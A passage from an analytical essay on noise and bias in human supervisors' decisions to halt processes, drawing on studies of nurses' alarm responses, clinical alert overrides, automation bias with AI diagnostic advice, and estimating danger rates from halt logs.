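The nurses' averages lie 2 above and 2 below the overall average, so the level noise is 2. If the nurses differed only in level, A would have given 9 and 5, and B would have given 5 and 1. Each actual rating is 1 away from that, so the pattern noise is 1. The squares of the level noise and the pattern noise add up to 5, which is also the average squared distance of the ratings from their own alarm's average (9 for low oxygen and 1 for the blocked line). The gap between the two alarms' averages is not counted as noise, because low oxygen may well be more urgent. One rating of each alarm per nurse is not enough to tell whether the pattern noise is stable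 or would disappear on another day.

### Two supervisors with equal skill

Level noise alone can badly distort a record of halts. Take two supervisors who distinguish danger equally well, with a d′ of 2, but whose criteria are −0.5 and +0.5. The formulas in the previous section give the first a hit rate of 93 per cent and a false-halt rate of 31 per cent. The second has a hit rate of 69 per cent and a false-halt rate of 7 per cent. If 5 per cent of episodes are dangerous, they will halt this often in 1,000 episodes:

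| | Criterion −0.5 | Criterion +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Halts in the 50 dangerous episodes** | 47 | 35 |
| **Halts in the 950 harmless episodes** | 293 | 63 |
| **Share of all episodes halted** | 34% | 10% |

The first supervisor halts more than three times as often as the second, though their episodes are equally dangerous and they are equally skilled. Neither acts at random. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* makes this point about courts, where two judges who each follow a fixed rule will produce noise if their rules differ.

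The first supervisor's criterion would be best if a missed danger were about 52 times as bad as a needless halt, and the second's would be best if it were 7 times as bad. If the true figure is 19, the best criterion is 0, which is also the average of their two criteria, so as a pair they have no bias. Yet each has a weighted error total of 357 per 1,000 episodes, compared with 301 for a supervisor at the best criterion, because one supervisor's needless halts do not make up for the dangers the other misses.

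*Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) repeats Kahneman and colleagues' observation that what looks like noise at one level of analysis may be a systematic difference at another. Someone who studied only the first supervisor would call her readiness to halt a bias. But for a patient who could have been assigned to either supervisor, the difference between them is noise, because the assignment is a matter of chance.

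Differences between supervisors distort a map of danger most when the supervisors watch different conditions. Suppose 5 per cent of episodes are dangerous in the first supervisor's condition and 20 per cent in the second's. The log will show halts in 34 per cent of episodes in the safer condition and 19 per cent in the more dangerous one. The halt rates would be equal only if 44 per cent of episodes in the second condition were dangerous.

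### How random error flattens the record

If the supervisors watch the same mixture of conditions, pooling their records avoids that reversal but makes them look less skilled than they are. Their pooled hit rate is 81 per cent and their pooled false-halt rate is 19 per cent, which gives a d′ of 1.77, although each supervisor's d′ is 2. Occasion noise also lowers the d′ measured from one person's record. If a supervisor's criterion varies from shift to shift with a standard deviation of 1, her measured d′ will be 1.41 when her true d′ is 2.

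In a log, lower apparent skill means a weaker link between danger and halting. The simplest way to see this is to imagine that random slips reverse a share *e* of a supervisor's decisions. If she ought to halt in a share *q* of the episodes of some condition, the log will show a halt rate of

e + (1 − 2e) × q

| Share of episodes that warrant a halt | No slips | 10% slips | 20% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
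| 2% | 2% | 11.6% | 21.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| 60% | 60% | 58% | 56% |

The most dangerous condition in the table has 30 times the halt rate of the least dangerous when there are no slips, but less than three times the rate when 20 per cent of decisions are slips. The conditions stay in the same order, but telling the first two apart with the same confidence then takes about nine times as many episodes.

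The order is reliable only if slips are equally common in every condition. If the 10 per cent condition is easy to judge and causes no slips, while the 2 per cent condition is confusing and causes slips in 10 per cent of cases, the log will show a higher halt rate for the safer condition (11.6 per cent against 10 per cent).

Random error can also look like bias. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people reason about probability correctly but with random variation. They find that this variation alone accounts for several well-known biases, including conservatism, which is the tendency to overestimate the probability of rare events and underestimate that of common ones. Ward staff who halt a process too often in safe conditions and too seldom in dangerous ones may therefore have no mistaken beliefs about either.

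### Infusion pumps in 90 institutions

Large differences between hospitals can suggest noise but don't prove it. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. All seven researchers work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer. Staff programmed 96 per cent of infusions through the drug library, which holds the dose limits, but institutions with the same rate of library use had very different alert rates. The average was 33 alerts per 100 infusions, with a standard deviation of 12.

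Dismissal rates varied much less. Staff dismissed an average of 96.4 per cent of the alerts that the pump let them dismiss, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. Souza and colleagues describe override behaviour as markedly different between institutions, which is easier to see in the share of alerts that staff did not dismiss. That share was 1.9 per cent at an institution one standard deviation below the average and 5.3 per cent, nearly three times as high, at an institution one standard deviation above it. Chance cannot explain the difference, because each data set held about 39,000 dismissible alerts on average, enough to keep random fluctuation to around 0.1 percentage points.

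All of this variation could come from differences in alert settings and patients. Three-fifths of the alerts went off because someone had changed the infusion rate by more than a preset percentage in one step. A hospital that sets a low percentage, or that has many patients whose drugs need frequent adjustment, will get more of these alerts even with identical staff, and more of them will deserve dismissal. Souza and colleagues had no data on patients, which drugs set off the alerts or why staff dismissed them, so they could not separate these causes from differences in judgement.

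Similar rates would not have shown that noise was low either. A hospital staffed equally by the two supervisors in the earlier example would halt in 22 per cent of episodes, the same rate as a hospital where everybody shared one criterion close to 0. Averages over thousands of decisions hide most of the disagreement between individuals.

### Pharmacogenomic alerts

Comparing specialties within one health system removes some differences in how alerts are configured, but the specialties may still see different mixes of cases. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,361 alerts at Sanford Health in the United States. The alert appears when a doctor prescribes a painkiller such as ibuprofen to a patient whose genes slow its breakdown, which raises the risk of side effects.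 The researchers counted an alert as accepted if the doctor lowered the dose, chose another painkiller or cancelled the order. Doctors accepted 63 per cent of alerts overall, but the rate varied widely between specialties.

| Specialty | Alerts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 75 | 96% |
| Inpatient | 462 | 86% |
| Orthopaedics | 371 | 69% |
| Family and internal medicine | 1,008 | 48% |
| Rheumatology | 112 | 43% |

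Most of the variation between specialties could come from differences in the patients they see. Doctors accepted 96 per cent of the alerts for patients who had never been prescribed one of these drugs, but 40 per cent for patients who had. Even if doctors in every specialty made decisions in the same way, a specialty that saw only new users would accept about 96 per cent of alerts, and one that saw only previous users about 40 per cent. Every specialty in the table falls between those figures. Dismissing the alert may also be good judgement when a patient has taken the drug for years without trouble.

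Massmann and colleagues then adjusted for earlier use and a few other factors. Earlier use multiplied the odds of dismissal by 39. Primary care doctors' odds of dismissing an alert were still 2.7 times those of doctors in other specialties, so if the others dismissed half their alerts for a given type of patient, primary care doctors would dismiss about 73 per cent. But the adjustment recorded earlier use only as yes or no. Doctors accepted 71 per cent of alerts when the last prescription was more than 409 days old and 25 per cent when it was more recent, so the remaining difference may arise because primary care doctors see more patients with recent prescriptions. The researchers did not compare individual doctors, so their model does not estimate level noise.

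Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, accounted for individual clinicians in an analysis of 2.8 million primary care alerts in New York. Clinicians seemed to act slightly less often on alerts for Black patients than for white patients, and more often on alerts for Asian and Hispanic patients, but these differences were no longer significant once the analysis adjusted for which alert appeared and which clinician saw it. The odds that a clinician would act on an alert fell by about 3 per cent with each hour of the working day. That may be occasion noise, though patients with afternoon appointments may differ from those seen in the morning.

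Even a log that names the clinician can fail to show who made the decision. In *A mixed-methods study assessing the performance of a clinical decision support tool*, an alert prompted staff to reconsider testing for a gut infection in patients who were taking laxatives. Junior staff often overrode it because a senior doctor had told them to order the test, and the log recorded the decision under the junior's name. Senior doctors who saw the alert themselves were much more likely to accept it.

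### Measuring noise with repeated cases

Researchers measure noise directly by giving several people the same cases, and by giving some people the same case twice. Kahneman and colleagues call the first part a *noise audit*. Because everyone judges the same cases, differences between cases cannot explain any disagreement. Differences between people show system noise, and differences between one person's two answers show occasion noise, provided that person does not remember the first answer. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* applies the method to the human answers that developers use to test AI systems, and finds enough noise to change the estimated performance of systems such as ChatGPT.

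Medical studies usually report agreement as *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives a hypothetical case in which obstetricians classify 20 traces of a baby's heart rate. Obstetrician A calls 6 abnormal, and obstetrician C calls the same 6 and 3 others abnormal. They agree on 17 of 20 (85 per cent). Chance alone would produce 52 per cent agreement, so kappa is 0.69. All three disagreements go the same way, as they would if C had a lower threshold for calling a trace abnormal. Kappa combines level and pattern noise, so readers could not detect this from kappa alone.

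In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, groups of three physicians reviewed the same alerts about unusual treatment after heart surgery, 222 in all, and said whether they would act on each. Pairs of physicians agreed on 66 to 80 per cent of alerts, with kappas between 0.32 and 0.59. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote, so the share of "true" alerts they report depends partly on who was in each group. The physicians worked from records, without the interruptions of a ward, and physicians may disagree more at the bedside.

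In *Pharmacotherapeutic actions related to drug interaction alerts*, Tukukino, Parodi López and colleagues (2024) presented the same fictional patient to 124 junior doctors in Sweden. Her ten drugs set off 11 alerts, and the doctors said they would change between zero and eight of the drugs. Disagreement depended heavily on the alert. About 96 per cent would act on repaglinide, a diabetes drug in the only alert of the most serious class, so two doctors picked at random would differ over it roughly 8 per cent of the time. They would differ nearly half the time over hydroxyzine, which was in a milder alert. Some of the disagreement over hydroxyzine may be justified, because the family medicine residents, who were much more willing to act on it, saw the patient at a follow-up visit, while the hospital interns saw her on the ward. Because the study used only one patient, it also cannot show whether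 a doctor who changed eight drugs would intervene as much in other cases.

People's response rates can differ by chance even if they are all equally likely to respond. In a simulated ward, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, exposed 15 nurses and nursing assistants to the same sequence of 18 alarms. They dealt with 69 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 10.5 percentage points. If each person had a 69 per cent chance of dealing with each alarm, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 10.9 points. The experiment therefore provides no evidence of level noise, though with so few people and alarms it could easily have missed some.

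Agreement is much better on narrow factual questions. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, report 95 per cent reliability between nurse scientists who used a fixed protocol to label 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms. In *Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements From Patients*, two physicians reading the same records agreed almost perfectly on whether clinicians had acted on an alert (κ = 0.96) but only moderately on why they had not (0.45). In *Interobserver agreement* (Rovas, Minkauskiene and colleagues, 2025), six clinicians who read 84 fetal heart traces agreed better on individual features than on the overall assessment. Agreement also varies between features. *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals*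 cites kappas of 0.75 for the baseline heart rate and 0.01 for how much it varies. If agreement on halting decisions is this uneven, noise will weaken the recorded link between condition and halting more for some conditions than for others, and ranking conditions by halt rate may put them in the wrong order.

Few studies give the same person the same case twice. Dlugos and colleagues describe one in which surgeons judged 19 test cases and later judged them again. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed. These changes measure only occasion noise, because a surgeon's stable quirks would produce the same answer both times. Dlugos and colleagues equate them with pattern noise as a whole, which also includes those quirks. In their review, they found only 14 studies of noise in doctors' decisions, none of which used the word "noise" in this sense. They excluded nurses, who answer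 most bedside alarms.

Repeated-case studies of those alarms are hard to assemble. Klopfenstein and colleagues, whose labelling method the first section described, note that no public dataset routinely records whether alarms were actionable and that labelling them case by case is slow. Researchers could use simulation instead. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* calculates each physician's d′ and decision threshold for transferring injured patients, both in simulated cases and in real practice. The same approach could be used with nurses and alarms to find out whether two nurses with different halt rates differ in skill, in threshold or only in their patients.

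## Bias: what shifts halting decisions in one direction

Averaging over many supervisors removes most of the noise from a record of halts, but it doesn't remove bias. Experience, workload and personal consequences can all shift a supervisor's criterion. We can call such a shift a bias only if we know where the best criterion is, and the best criterion also shifts when danger becomes more common or the consequences of halting or not halting change.

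### Useless alarms and slower responses

Hospital staff often attribute slow responses to *alarm fatigue*. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines it as responding more slowly and less often to medical device alarms. This definition covers any slowdown, whether the nurse is worn out or has learned that the alarms are rarely important.

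*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, the video study by Bonafide and colleagues that found so few actionable alarms, also measured how quickly nurses came. It covered 36 nurses and 40 patients, half in intensive care and half on a general ward. The researchers analysed 647 alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room and could have signalled a life-threatening problem. They measured the time from each alarm until the nurse entered or looked in through a door or window, and counted the nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

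| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Modelled response time (minutes) | Observed median (minutes) | Time by which nurses had answered 90% (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intensive care, 0–29** | 2.8 | 1.6 | 18.6 |
| **Intensive care, 30–79** | 5.3 | 6.3 | 22.5 |
| **Intensive care, 80 or more** | 8.5 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| **Ward, 0–29** | 7.7 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| **Ward, 30–79** | 11.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
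| **Ward, 80 or more** | 15.6 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

The modelled time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. In both places the two higher groups differed significantly from the lowest, but not from each other. The highest group had only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

On the ward, the median response time was shorter in the highest group than in the lowest, but a quarter of the alarms in the highest group went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer. This suggests that nurses left some alarms for much longer rather than responding more slowly to all of them. They may have been choosing between alarms, or a few patients may account for most of the long waits.

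Bonafide and colleagues consider the results consistent with alarm fatigue, but their sample was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. They say that workload, age and severity of illness could also explain the results. A nurse whose patient sets off many alarms probably has more to do, and would be slower even if the alarms themselves had no effect on her. The nurses also knew they were being filmed, and four said this made them respond faster.

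### The larger study of 2017

Bonafide and colleagues then filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children on a medical unit for 551 hours. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the children's monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 (one in 235) were actionable. With more data, the researchers could adjust for several factors at once. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, but it varied greatly.

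| Factor | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of alarm** | Lethal arrhythmia, 1.2 min | Any other, 10.4 min |
| **Nurse's assignment** | One patient, 3.5 min | Two or more, 10.6 min |
| **Nurse's experience** | Under a year, 4.4 min | A year or more, 8.8 min |
| **Patient's service** | Complex care, 5.3 min | General paediatrics, 11.1 min |
| **Earlier alarm that needed intervention** | Yes, 5.5 min | No, 10.7 min |
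| **Family at the bedside** | Absent, 6.3 min | Present, 11.7 min |

*Study*, a Becker's Hospital Review news summary of the same research, also reports that response times rose by 15 per cent with each hour of the shift. If that compounds, a nurse takes about three times as long to respond after eight hours as at the start.

The number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours, the main variable in the first study, had no effect on response time in the second. A shortage of alarms is unlikely to explain this, since the monitors produced about 21 an hour, compared with 18 in the first study, excluding one extreme patient. Workload or differences between patients may therefore have produced the earlier result on the ward, as the researchers had warned. The second study did not include intensive care, where the first had found the steepest rise in response times.

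Alarm load had a small and uneven effect on how quickly staff confirmed alarms in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), which covers 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm milder clinical ones. The median rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms per hour for severe alarms, and for every 4.8 for mild ones. Staff seem to have prioritized the most severe alarms when alarms were frequent, though a confirmation shows only that somebody pressed a button. Mild alarms also stop by themselves if the patient recovers, so staff have less reason to hurry to confirm them.

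### When a slow response is the best one

If only one alarm in 235 is actionable, a nurse who spends two minutes on each will spend nearly eight hours per actionable alarm. At 21 alarms an hour, one patient would take up more than 40 minutes of every hour. She could not do this for two patients, and trying would take time from medicines, feeding and other work that keeps children safe. To minimize expected harm, she should go at once only if the harm from delay is more than about 234 times the harm from interrupting her other work. That is probably true for a possible cardiac arrest, but probably not for a heart rate slightly above its limit in a crying child.

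According to Healio, Bonafide and colleagues think nurses use rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm is to signal a life-threatening condition. Most of the factors in the table fit this theory. For instance, children in complex care are more fragile, and a parent at the bedside can call for help.

*Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) followed nine nurses at work and recorded the reasons they gave for their responses to alarms. The nurses noticed 45 alarms from outside the patient's room and went in for 15. When they stayed out, they mostly said that the alarm had been brief, that they had just checked the child, or that a relative or colleague was in the room. They judged a clinical intervention necessary in only 14 of all 207 responses.

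A patient's own history of useless alarms is also evidence about whether the next alarm is actionable. In the first video study, the text message that told a nurse about an alarm gave the room number and the word "monitor", with no clinical details. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of alarms are actionable for half of all patients and 2 per cent for the other half. For a patient the nurse has just met, the probability that an alarm is actionable is 1.05 per cent. After 80 useless alarms in a row, the patient probably belongs to the first group, and the probability falls to 0.44 per cent. A nurse with perfect judgement would therefore become slower to answer that patient's alarms, and the count of recent useless alarms would predict her slowness.

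The best evidence that nurses judge well is their response to the 50 actionable alarms, which took under a minute on average, according to *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, a summary from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, which ran the study. In Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, Bonafide concludes from the findings that the nurses' "intuition was correct". The same article quotes a commentary by nursing researchers Azizeh Sowan and Charles Reed, who call the response times "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital and expect worse at hospitals with fewer resources.

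These two views are compatible, because the nurses may have made excellent use of poor alarms that still left children waiting. But 50 alarms are too few to establish how often nurses would miss a rare emergency. Reviewers are also more likely to class an alarm as actionable if somebody came and treated the patient. And an average under a minute could hide one very late response, which is what hospitals fear.

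Some dismissals are much harder to defend. AHRQ, the US government's health care quality research agency, describes a man with a recent heart attack, diabetes and kidney failure. Staff had silenced all his heart-monitor alarms, and nobody checked on him for about four hours, when a nurse found him dead. AHRQ calls the silencing an error that contributed to his death. Staff who ignore one alarm can still respond to the next, but by silencing them all they gave up any later warning from the monitor, for a patient at high risk of a fatal change in heart rhythm.

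### How to tell good judgement from fatigue

Suppose 5 per cent of a ward's alarms signal danger, until new monitors add so many harmless alarms that the share falls to 1 per cent. Missing a dangerous alarm is 19 times as bad as answering a harmless one, and a rested nurse has a d′ of 2. Her best criterion therefore rises from 0 to 0.83. The table shows four nurses who each receive 1,000 alarms from the new monitors, 10 of them dangerous.

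| Nurse | d′ | Criterion | Dangerous alarms answered (of 10) | Harmless alarms answered (of 990) | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeps her old criterion** | 2 | 0 | 8.4 | 157 | 187 |
| **Adjusts correctly** | 2 | 0.83 | 5.7 | 34 | 115 |
| **Adjusts too far** | 2 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6 | 138 |
| **Has become less discerning** | 1 | 0.33 | 5.7 | 203 | 284 |

The second nurse makes the best decisions, though she answers fewer than a quarter as many alarms as the first. A manager who ranked the nurses by alarms answered would put the fourth at the top. Even the correct adjustment raises missed dangers from 1.6 to 4.3 in every 10, which is a reason to remove useless alarms instead of telling nurses to try harder.

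To tell these nurses apart, researchers need to know which alarms signalled real danger from a source other than the nurses' responses. They could then calculate d′ and the criterion as useless alarms accumulate. A stable d′ and a criterion that follows the optimal criterion would indicate good judgement. A falling d′, or a criterion that keeps rising after the optimal criterion has stopped, would indicate fatigue.

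Useless alarms from a nurse's *other* patients would provide another test. They are weak evidence about whether this patient is in danger, so once the analysis accounts for workload, they should slow a nurse whose attention is wearing out but not one who is merely learning which monitors to trust. Both of Bonafide and colleagues' studies tested for the effect of recent useless alarms, but the first counted only those from the same patient, which should slow the nurse under either explanation.

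Researchers could also ask nurses, before they enter the room, to estimate how likely the patient is to need help. If a nurse's estimates are accurate and she is still slow, she is probably weighing the alarm against other work. If they are far too low, the useless alarms have led her to underestimate the chance that a patient needs help. A rest break would also help to separate the explanations, since it should restore a tired nurse's speed but would not change what she knows about the alarms.

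The 15 per cent slowdown per hour is the best sign of real fatigue in the 2017 study, because alarms do not obviously become less trustworthy as a shift goes on. It isn't conclusive, though, since by the afternoon a nurse also knows her patients better and may have more unfinished work.

### A recent emergency

A real emergency should have the opposite effect to a run of useless alarms. In 2015, Bonafide and colleagues suspected that nurses who had rescued a patient would respond faster to that patient's later alarms, but they had too few such cases to check. Their second study supported the idea: the response time was 5.5 minutes after an alarm that had needed intervention and 10.7 minutes otherwise.

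This is not yet evidence of bias, because a child who needed help this morning is more likely than others to need it again, and a nurse ought to lower her criterion for that child. It would be a bias if she also became quicker to respond to other patients, or to halt their treatment, when their risk had not changed. The doctor in the previous section makes this mistake when he sends a farmer for an angiogram because he once missed a diagnosis in another farmer. To detect this bias, researchers would have to compare a nurse's responses to her other patients before and after the emergency, allowing for the time the emergency took.

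### Workload

Nurses with one patient responded in about a third of the time taken by nurses with two or more. Some of the gap may arise because hospitals tend to assign a nurse to a single patient when that patient is very sick. The rest could be sensible, because a nurse who leaves one patient to check on another puts the first at some risk, so the interruption is worthwhile only if the probability of danger to the second is higher.

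But workload can also stop a nurse from deciding at all. In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit*, nurses twice pointed out that they couldn't hear one patient's alarm from another patient's room. In such a case, a log would show an unanswered alarm even though the nurse had made no decision about it.

Zhu and colleagues interviewed 27 intensive care nurses in southwest China about how they cope with alarms. Experienced nurses said they finished the task at hand before going to an alarm that wasn't urgent. New nurses tended to stop what they were doing for any alarm, or failed to notice one sounding beside them. In the 2017 study, first-year nurses were twice as fast, which may be partly because they didn't distinguish between alarms. If so, the slower, experienced nurses have better judgement.

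Some of the other habits in these interviews are dangerous. One nurse said that when a pump runs out at night, staff sometimes rush to prepare the next infusion and skip steps. Another had seen colleagues turn off blood pressure monitoring so that no alarm would sound however low the pressure fell. Like silencing the heart monitor, this raises the criterion for halting and also removes the evidence that any later decision to halt would depend on.

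### Personal costs and blame

The cost-based threshold assumes that the supervisor weighs harm to the patient and nothing else. In practice she may also have to restart the machine, write a report and face an annoyed surgeon. In the earlier example, with costs of 1 and 19, the threshold is 5 per cent. If each needless halt also costs the supervisor 2 in trouble, and she gives that trouble full weight, her threshold becomes

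(1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 19) = 3/22 ≈ 14 per cent

She will then let the process run when the probability of danger is 10 per cent, even though halting would be better for the patient. Herrmann describes the same mechanism in arguing that people avoid emergency stops with slow restarts.

Fear of blame can move the threshold either way. If the supervisor expects blame for a missed danger and minds it as much as the harm itself, her threshold falls to 1/(1 + 19 + 19), or 2.6 per cent, and she halts too readily. If colleagues criticise needless halts but rarely hear about missed dangers, her threshold rises. If blame is proportional to the harm from each error, the threshold stays at 5 per cent. These examples illustrate how blame could work. The factors reported from the 2017 study do not include blame, so they don't show how large its effect is on a ward.

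Shared responsibility can weaken the fear of blame for a missed danger. Most of the 20 emergency staff whom Johansson and colleagues interviewed felt the whole team was responsible for alarms, though probably the nurse most of all. One physician said that when the nurse is away, the others may not react because each thinks the alarm is somebody else's problem. If everyone reasons this way, the team's threshold for responding can be much higher than any member would choose alone.

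### Automation bias and complacency

Supervisors learn not to interfere with a machine that is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, defines *automation bias* as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. *Complacency* is checking the machine too seldom because it has worked well so far. A complacent supervisor misses contradictory information that a supervisor with automation bias may see but give too little weight.

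Researchers in aviation described complacency and automation bias long before clinicians used today's AI. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appeared mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. They also distinguished errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation has not alerted them, from errors of commission, in which people follow its wrong advice.

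Judging complacency, like judging slow responses to alarms, requires a standard. We can call a supervisor complacent only if we know how often she should check. If a process fails once in 1,000 checks and each check costs $1, checking is worthwhile only when catching a failure saves more than $1,000. A supervisor who rarely checks a very reliable machine may therefore be right, and missing a first failure doesn't prove her wrong.

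*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The drop was smaller among very experienced readers, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

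### Trials of wrong AI advice

Doctors also did worse with wrong advice from a chatbot, even when they could choose whether to consult it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment with 44 physicians recruited in Pakistan in 2025, all with 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

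The physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), or about 28 points on the three flawed cases if they account for all of it. Because both groups had AI advice, some of the gap may come from help the second group did not receive rather than harm from errors it accepted.

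In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI system produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only 140, chosen at random. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9 per cent) where its suggestion was visible and 19 of 47 (40.4 per cent) where it was hidden.

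About seven-tenths of the agreement with wrong suggestions might have happened anyway, because hard cases mislead both doctors and AI. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anything from slightly protective to very harmful. Overall, showing the suggestions increased the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's three diagnoses was correct, from 65 to 75 per cent. The cases were deliberately difficult, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

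Accepting most of an AI's advice isn't in itself a sign of bias. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images without help and then saw the AI's recommendation. They disagreed with it in 499 of 1,300 assessments and switched to its answer in 79 per cent of those. They were right 95.9 per cent of the time when they switched and 31.7 per cent of the time when they kept their own answer, so the AI must have been right in between 76 and 90 per cent of the disagreements. If the clinicians had chosen at random when to switch, as people do when they match probabilities, they would have been right in no more than about 90 per cent of the cases where they switched. They were therefore exercising some judgement, though they might have done better by switching more often.

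People sometimes trust AI too little. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for changes in the gullet disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16 per cent of cases. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either a human or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. The direction of the bias may depend on how the advice reaches the person, since a reader whose job is to check a first opinion may be more sceptical than a doctor who consults an assistant for help.

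Experts also seem less likely to follow wrong advice, according to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review in which 13 studies separated correct from incorrect advice. In the endoscopy study, however, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI supported.

Most of these experiments measure what clinicians believe, whereas a halt is an action. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* measured both belief and action in trainee radiologists who read breast images with AI risk estimates. When the estimate was wrong but the trainee had classified the image correctly, the trainee still changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4 per cent of cases. Trainees combined a wrong classification with the right management in only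 4.3 per cent of evaluations. Fear of blame is one possible reason, since a trainee who follows the AI can share responsibility for the result. A supervisor may likewise recognise a danger and still let the machine carry on, and someone who read the log would conclude that she had seen nothing wrong.

Telling people when to be suspicious of automated advice may reduce automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's benchmark score and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on three other AI models' ratings of the advice. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light gave them new evidence about which advice was wrong,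 so they may have made better decisions without becoming less inclined to trust a machine.

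## From override rates to danger: the argument and its premises

A halt is evidence of danger even when the supervisor's decisions are noisy or biased, as long as she halts more often in dangerous episodes than in harmless ones. The strength of the evidence depends on her hit rate, her false-halt rate and how common dangerous episodes are.

### What a single halt is worth

Suppose 10 per cent of episodes are dangerous, and a supervisor has a hit rate (s) of 0.9 and a false-halt rate (f) of 0.1. In 1,000 episodes, she halts 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Half of the episodes she halts are dangerous, so a halt raises the probability that an episode is dangerous from 10 to 50 per cent. Of the 820 episodes she doesn't halt, 10 are dangerous, so the absence of a halt lowers the probability to about 1 per cent.

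The calculation is shorter in odds:

odds of danger after a halt = odds before × s / f

odds of danger without a halt = odds before × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

Here s / f is 9, so a halt raises the odds of danger from 1:9 to 1:1. If only 1 per cent of episodes were dangerous, the same halt would raise the probability of danger to 8 per cent.

How strongly a halt indicates danger also depends on who halted. The section on noise described two equally skilled supervisors, one with a criterion of −0.5 and the other with +0.5. When 10 per cent of episodes are dangerous, a halt by the first raises the probability of danger to 25 per cent, and a halt by the second raises it to 53 per cent, because she rarely halts without cause. If the log omits the supervisor's name, we can infer only a blended figure of about 32 per cent.

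### From one halt to a halt rate

A log shows how often supervisors halted in some condition, and the aim is to work back to how often the condition was dangerous. Let *h* be the halt rate and *p* the share of episodes that are dangerous. Halts come from both kinds of episode, so

h = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (h − f) / (s − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Researchers now use it to correct the verdicts of AI judges, language models that grade the output of other AI systems. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in that setting. A supervisor who halts a process has the same role as the test or the judge.

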